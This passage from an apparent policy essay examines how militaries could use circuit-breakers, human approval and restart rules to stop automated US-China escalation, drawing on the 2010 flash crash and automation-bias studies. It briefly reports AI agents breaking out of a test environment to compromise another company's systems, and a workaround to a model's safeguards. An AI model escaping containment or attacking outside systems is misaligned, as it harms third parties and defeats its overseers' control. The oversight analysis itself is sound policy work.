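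The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two phrases come from the same sentence but describe different rules. Taken literally, the first would forbid a ship's defences from shooting down a missile automatically. The second would allow that, and would also allow automatic jamming or warning shots if those don't count as major. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

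Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* that Beijing refuses to engage on nuclear weapons or missile defence but seems more willing to discuss AI, where it knows it is behind. If he is right, any Chinese interest in limits could fade as the gap narrows. The United States has less reason to accept limits while it is ahead.

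The less publicised talks between officers may be closer to what is needed at the reef. American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels for managing a crisis, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defence ministry said the aim was to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation (Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026)). Two weeks later, naval officers met in Shanghai to review a year of encounters under the 2014 rules (Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026)).

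The short public summaries of these meetings don't mention uncrewed craft. But the officers already discuss how close ships and aircraft may come to each other, and they have agreed on an agenda for 2027. They could add a minimum distance for uncrewed boats without waiting for negotiators in Geneva to define autonomous weapons.

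## Pauses and human approval as circuit-breakers

A military can limit its own machines without an agreement with a rival. One way is a circuit-breaker, a preset limit that halts or slows automated action until a person approves resuming it. The idea comes from stock exchanges, and people who recommend it for weapons usually cite the American market crash of 6 May 2010.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

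The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the share-market regulator, the SEC. At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A program did the selling and was set to keep sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

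High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. These trades counted as volume, so the selling program sold faster. The price fell more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. Each program was following its own rule, as with the two booksellers on Amazon.

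At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Duffy (2010), the chairman of the exchange's parent company, told a Senate committee that the market reopened at 1056.75 and rose to 1097 within three minutes, a gain of almost 4%. The pause had given buyers time to place orders. The fall ended even though the selling program that had started it kept running for several more minutes while prices rose.

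Nobody needed to know the cause of the crash, either. Years later a British trader, Navinder Sarao, whom the 2010 report hadn't mentioned, pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake sell orders. American prosecutors said those orders had contributed to the crash.

The pause covered only the futures. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, some at a penny. The exchanges cancelled those trades afterwards.

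Regulators then added limits for individual shares. The first version, in June 2010, paused a share for five minutes after a sharp price move. It acted only after a trade had happened, so a single mistaken trade could set it off. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the replacement, approved in 2012, which blocks trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price does not move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The bands double in width at the start and end of the day. The regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market to falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, because the 2010 crash had not been broad enough to trigger the old ones.

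### Why a battlefield is not a stock exchange

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by an American infantry commander, a mathematician and a former bond trader, proposes that arms treaties require a circuit-breaker in every autonomous weapon and decision-support system. The breaker would trip when an "escalation metric" rose too quickly. The metric might combine the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Offensive action would then pause or shrink, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

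The three writers acknowledge the main obstacle, which is that a financial exchange can halt all its traders at once, but nobody can halt every side in a war. If one military pauses, its rival may keep shooting. A missile strike also cannot be cancelled the next morning, as a trade can.

Buyers came back to the market in 2010 because they could profit from low prices, but nobody profits in the same way from stepping into a firefight. A five-second pause between two weapons may therefore achieve little unless a person uses it or the programs' rules lapse when nothing happens for a few seconds.

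The proposed metric is also too slow for the encounter at the reef, which involves one ship, one aircraft and one front. The number of combatants would stay the same until well after the first shot. A treaty looks distant too. At UN talks in March 2026, the United States declined to accept fixed thresholds that could constrain its operations, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. For now, each military would have to build its own circuit-breaker.

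A circuit-breaker that covers only part of a force may not produce a pause. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares while other exchanges did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that this made the fall worse, though their final report did not treat it as a dominant factor. If the patrol aircraft stops jamming but a shore station on the same side continues, the frigate's crew will not notice the pause. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds the same weakness in civilian AI agents, where a stop at one point can leave the activity running elsewhere. The limit should therefore apply to the whole encounter and count the actions of every unit on one's own side.

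### What should trip the breaker

CNAS gives an example of an order that a human commander can follow: "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war." A fixed reaction rule can't balance those two aims, but a circuit-breaker does so crudely by letting the machine defend the claim up to a limit and then handing the decision to a person.

| Trigger | What it catches | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
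| **Rate of fire** | A sudden runaway exchange | A real mass attack also trips it |
| **Area** | Fighting that spreads to new places | A dangerous exchange can stay within one small area |
| **Number of exchanges** | Any repeated action and reply, even without gunfire | A rival can stop one short of the limit, then start again |
| **Disagreement between sensors** | Some misreadings and some spoofing | A rival can jam one sensor to cause disagreement |

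Counting exchanges suits the reef best, because the trouble there begins with radar and jamming. The count should include any act that the other side might respond to. A limit triggered by disagreement between sensors should block attacks but not defences, or an enemy could disarm a ship by blinding one camera.

Things other than the enemy can also trigger a pause. The Belfer Center describes warning systems that pause an engagement when they detect civilians passing through or symbols that mark humanitarian sites.

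The SEC's change from pausing after a trade to blocking the trade matters even more for weapons, because a breaker that trips after a missile is launched does not prevent that launch. The software should check each proposed action against the limit before carrying it out.

A known limit can also hasten the action it is supposed to prevent. China introduced a market-wide circuit-breaker for stocks on 4 January 2016. It closed the markets early on two of its first four days, and regulators suspended it, partly because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before a halt could stop them. A commander who sees the count nearing its limit might likewise order a strike while the system still allows one. To avoid creating that rush, a limit on automated action should leave commanders free to act on their own authority.

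### Falling back and starting again

Switching a weapon off is rarely safe. A ship with its defences switched off is an easy target, and an uncrewed aircraft that shuts down will crash. For the patrol aircraft, a reasonable fallback is to stop jamming, turn away from the ship, keep its receivers on and broadcast its position. It should do the same if it loses contact with its base. Otherwise it might keep fighting after a ceasefire, like the submarine in Leys's example.

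Self-defence should continue during the pause, but the designers have to define this exception narrowly. Both sides at the reef would call their own actions self-defence, so a general exception would leave the pause with no effect. The designers can base the exception on what is physically happening. A system could then shoot down a missile in flight or jam the radar guiding it, but it would need human approval to jam a radar when no missile is in the air.

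A named officer should have the duty to stop the system, even if many others have the power to do so. Giving everyone that power is simple, but it does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez describes a man who became caught at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

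Stopping an attack also requires less knowledge than retaliating. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An automatic counterattack would have required identifying the attacker much sooner.

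Restarting a system is more dangerous than pausing it and gets less attention. Perez surveyed forty sets of AI rules from the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when operation may resume. In 2003, a Patriot battery killed a US Navy pilot when it came off standby with automatic fire still switched on.

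A restart should therefore leave the weapon in a more cautious mode. The officer should also have to record what tripped the breaker and what has changed since. In a civilian precedent from June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two models after someone demonstrated a way round their safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, then restored access in stages over the next three weeks, after training a filter that blocked the method.

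Two people should approve the restart of any weapon that could start a wider war. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) recommends borrowing two-person approval from nuclear command and limiting how much of a force any one point of control can reach. Torges expects commanders to accept protections against hackers more readily than checks on their own orders. Two-person approval also has to protect the stop command, because an enemy who could forge it could pause a whole fleet.

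### The time budget

Suppose a duty officer needs five minutes to intervene: half a minute for the alert to arrive, a minute to understand it, two minutes to check another source, a minute to decide and half a minute for the order to take effect. Two systems that trade moves every ten seconds complete 30 exchanges in that time.

The damage this allows depends on the loop gain. The table uses two values from the earlier illustration, 1.053 (from a 30% sensor error) and 1.44.

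| What ends the exchange | Exchanges | Growth at a gain of 1.053 | Growth at a gain of 1.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer who needs five minutes | 30 | 4.7 times | Over 50,000 times |
| An officer who needs half as long | 15 | 2.2 times | About 240 times |
| An automatic limit of three exchanges | 3 | 1.2 times | 3 times |

Real forces would run out of ammunition long before a 50,000-fold increase, so that figure means both sides would have used everything they had. Training the officer to work twice as fast does not help much at the higher gain. The automatic limit has to take effect first, so that the officer's five minutes fall inside the pause.

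A military can also work backwards from the growth it will tolerate. If G is the loop gain and M the largest acceptable growth, the number of exchanges to allow is at most

n = ln M / ln G

A limit that keeps force from more than doubling allows 13 exchanges at a gain of 1.053 but only one at 1.44. Nobody knows the rival's rule in advance, so designers should set the limit using the highest gain they consider plausible.

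The pause must also last until an officer responds. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisers thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but could be too short if major news broke. Share trading restarts automatically after a halt. If a weapon did the same and the officer was late to respond, it would return to the same confrontation under the same rules.

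Human decisions are likely to come late in a crisis because many breakers may trip at once. If 20 patrol boats stop together and one officer spends five minutes on each, the last boat waits an hour and 40 minutes. Department of Defense policy requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify how many decisions one person can handle. A military should set that limit before it deploys the boats.

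### Whether people catch a machine's errors

A pause helps only if the person who ends it decides better than the machine would have. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest relevant experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

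Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and was 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. If they are right, a short introductory course could make operators trust AI more than they should, though the study compared people with different levels of AI background and did not train anyone.

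However, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got only 53% right in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The 23% therefore measures reliance on advice, only part of which was automation bias.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) separated good advice from bad. In May 2025, the researchers ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Only about half of those rounds contained wrong advice, so the rates when the AI was wrong were about twice as high, at roughly 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

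The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against 52%, and people who can see the answer need less advice. But the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, so military training or experience with AI may have helped. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but a misleading one would probably have influenced them too.

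Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This figure is probably far too high. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with them. A cadet who gave the right answer, received matching advice and kept that answer would then count as rejecting the advice.

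People would probably be less independent at work than they were in the experiments. Every participant gave an answer before seeing the advice, while an officer using targeting software often sees the recommendation first. Participants also faced no danger and had no superior waiting for a result. The study could not measure errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the software gave no alert. The advice concerned one aircraft with three visible features, which is much easier to check than a page of fluent argument from a language model.

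### How approval becomes a formality

The most common cause is probably the volume of targets. At the Iran war's average of about 340 targets a day, one officer approving all of them in a 12-hour shift would have had about two minutes for each. Giving every target half an hour would have taken more than 20 officers working eight hours a day. The military has not said how many people shared the work. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised the same worry at a hearing in Washington in September.

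The screen can also give the officer too little information to judge an alarm. ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, imagines an officer who has time to read the software's 94% confidence score but not to ask what the remaining 6% contains. She authorises the strike and the system logs her approval. The scenario is invented, but confidence scores can mislead in practice. If attacks are rare, most alarms with a score of 94% can still be false.

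People find it harder to check a reliable machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has approved 500 correct recommendations has had no practice at rejecting a wrong one. Sometimes the organisation is at fault because it has procedures that require people to follow the software or targets that reward speed.

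Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, contrasts Petrov's doubts in 1983 with the false report about a Chinese ship in 2026. Petrov's colleagues could check the satellite's picture, but readers of the 2026 report had nothing to check it against. More reviewers would have helped only if they had other information, just as a second sensor helps only if its errors are independent of the first's.

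The most important remedy is therefore to give people a source that the software did not use or write. Kahn and colleagues report that designs that make people verify a result independently work best against automation bias, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

Officers can also record their own judgment before seeing the machine's, as the participants did. The software should then show the best reason to doubt its conclusion, such as "this ship has used its radar as a warning on three earlier patrols". Unlike a confidence percentage, a specific reason gives the officer something to check. But software that is badly wrong may also pick the wrong reason for doubt, so this cannot replace the independent source.

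People must also be able to reject a model's advice as easily as they accept it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes that people should be able to override a model without disrupting the rest of the work, and see which version and data produced its advice. Ambiguous or very serious cases would go automatically to a higher level, and no output could trigger force directly. The proposal is a set of design principles and has not been tested in trials.

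Finally, commanders can keep planting errors in routine work after the testers have finished. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. If a crew catches all of 60 planted errors, its commander can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of errors like those. A crew that missed errors as often as the cadets did would miss about five of the 60. The planted errors must stay off live warning systems, because a training exercise once appeared on American screens as a Soviet attack.

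### Whether a one-sided pause invites attack

An opponent can exploit a cautious side's pauses, an objection that came up in RAND's wargame. The opponent might even trigger a circuit-breaker with a feint to cause a pause.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law replies that a short-term tactical defeat may be worth accepting to keep a skirmish from becoming a war. This argument is persuasive for a patrol boat near a reef, but much less so for an island's coastal defences during a landing, when a few lost hours could decide the war.

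An accidental spiral needs both sides to keep responding. If one side pauses, the loop gain falls to zero whatever the other side's software does. The side that pauses takes the other side's last reply without answering it.

In the earlier paired test, the frigate fired a warning shot because the patrol aircraft had jammed it twice within a minute. Suppose the aircraft's designers allow one burst of jamming every five minutes unless a person approves more or a missile is in flight. The aircraft then jams once and turns away, so the frigate does not fire. The designers can set this limit without knowing the frigate's rule or getting the other navy's agreement.

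Whether a pause is too dangerous depends on what a deliberate attacker could gain before it ended.

| System that pauses for five minutes | What an attacker could gain | Is the objection sound? |
|---|---|---|
| **A ship's last defence against missiles** | The ship | Yes, so interception should continue |
| **A drone swarm within range of a rival's swarm** | Most of the swarm, in one salvo | Yes, so keep the swarms further apart |
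| **Automated artillery in a war already under way** | Ground and lives | Mostly, though limits on area can still apply |
| **The patrol aircraft's jammer, with no missile in flight** | Five minutes of radar tracking | No |
| **A cyber counterattack, while blocking continues** | Some time to hide | No |
| **Software that recommends targets for a planned strike** | A short delay to the strike | Usually not |

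The objection therefore holds mainly for systems that intercept weapons or might lose everything to the first shot. It is weak for systems that retaliate, provoke or advise, which are the most likely to turn a misreading into an exchange of fire.

Predictable pauses leave some danger because a rival could plan around them. To prevent this, a military could keep the exact limits secret while announcing that it has breakers, so that a rival is less likely to mistake a pause for weakness. It could also set different limits for peace and war, as the SEC's price bands widen when trading is normally volatile. Leaders would be most tempted to loosen the limits during a crisis, when an accidental exchange is most likely and a pause is most useful. Changing the limits should therefore need the same two approvals as a restart.
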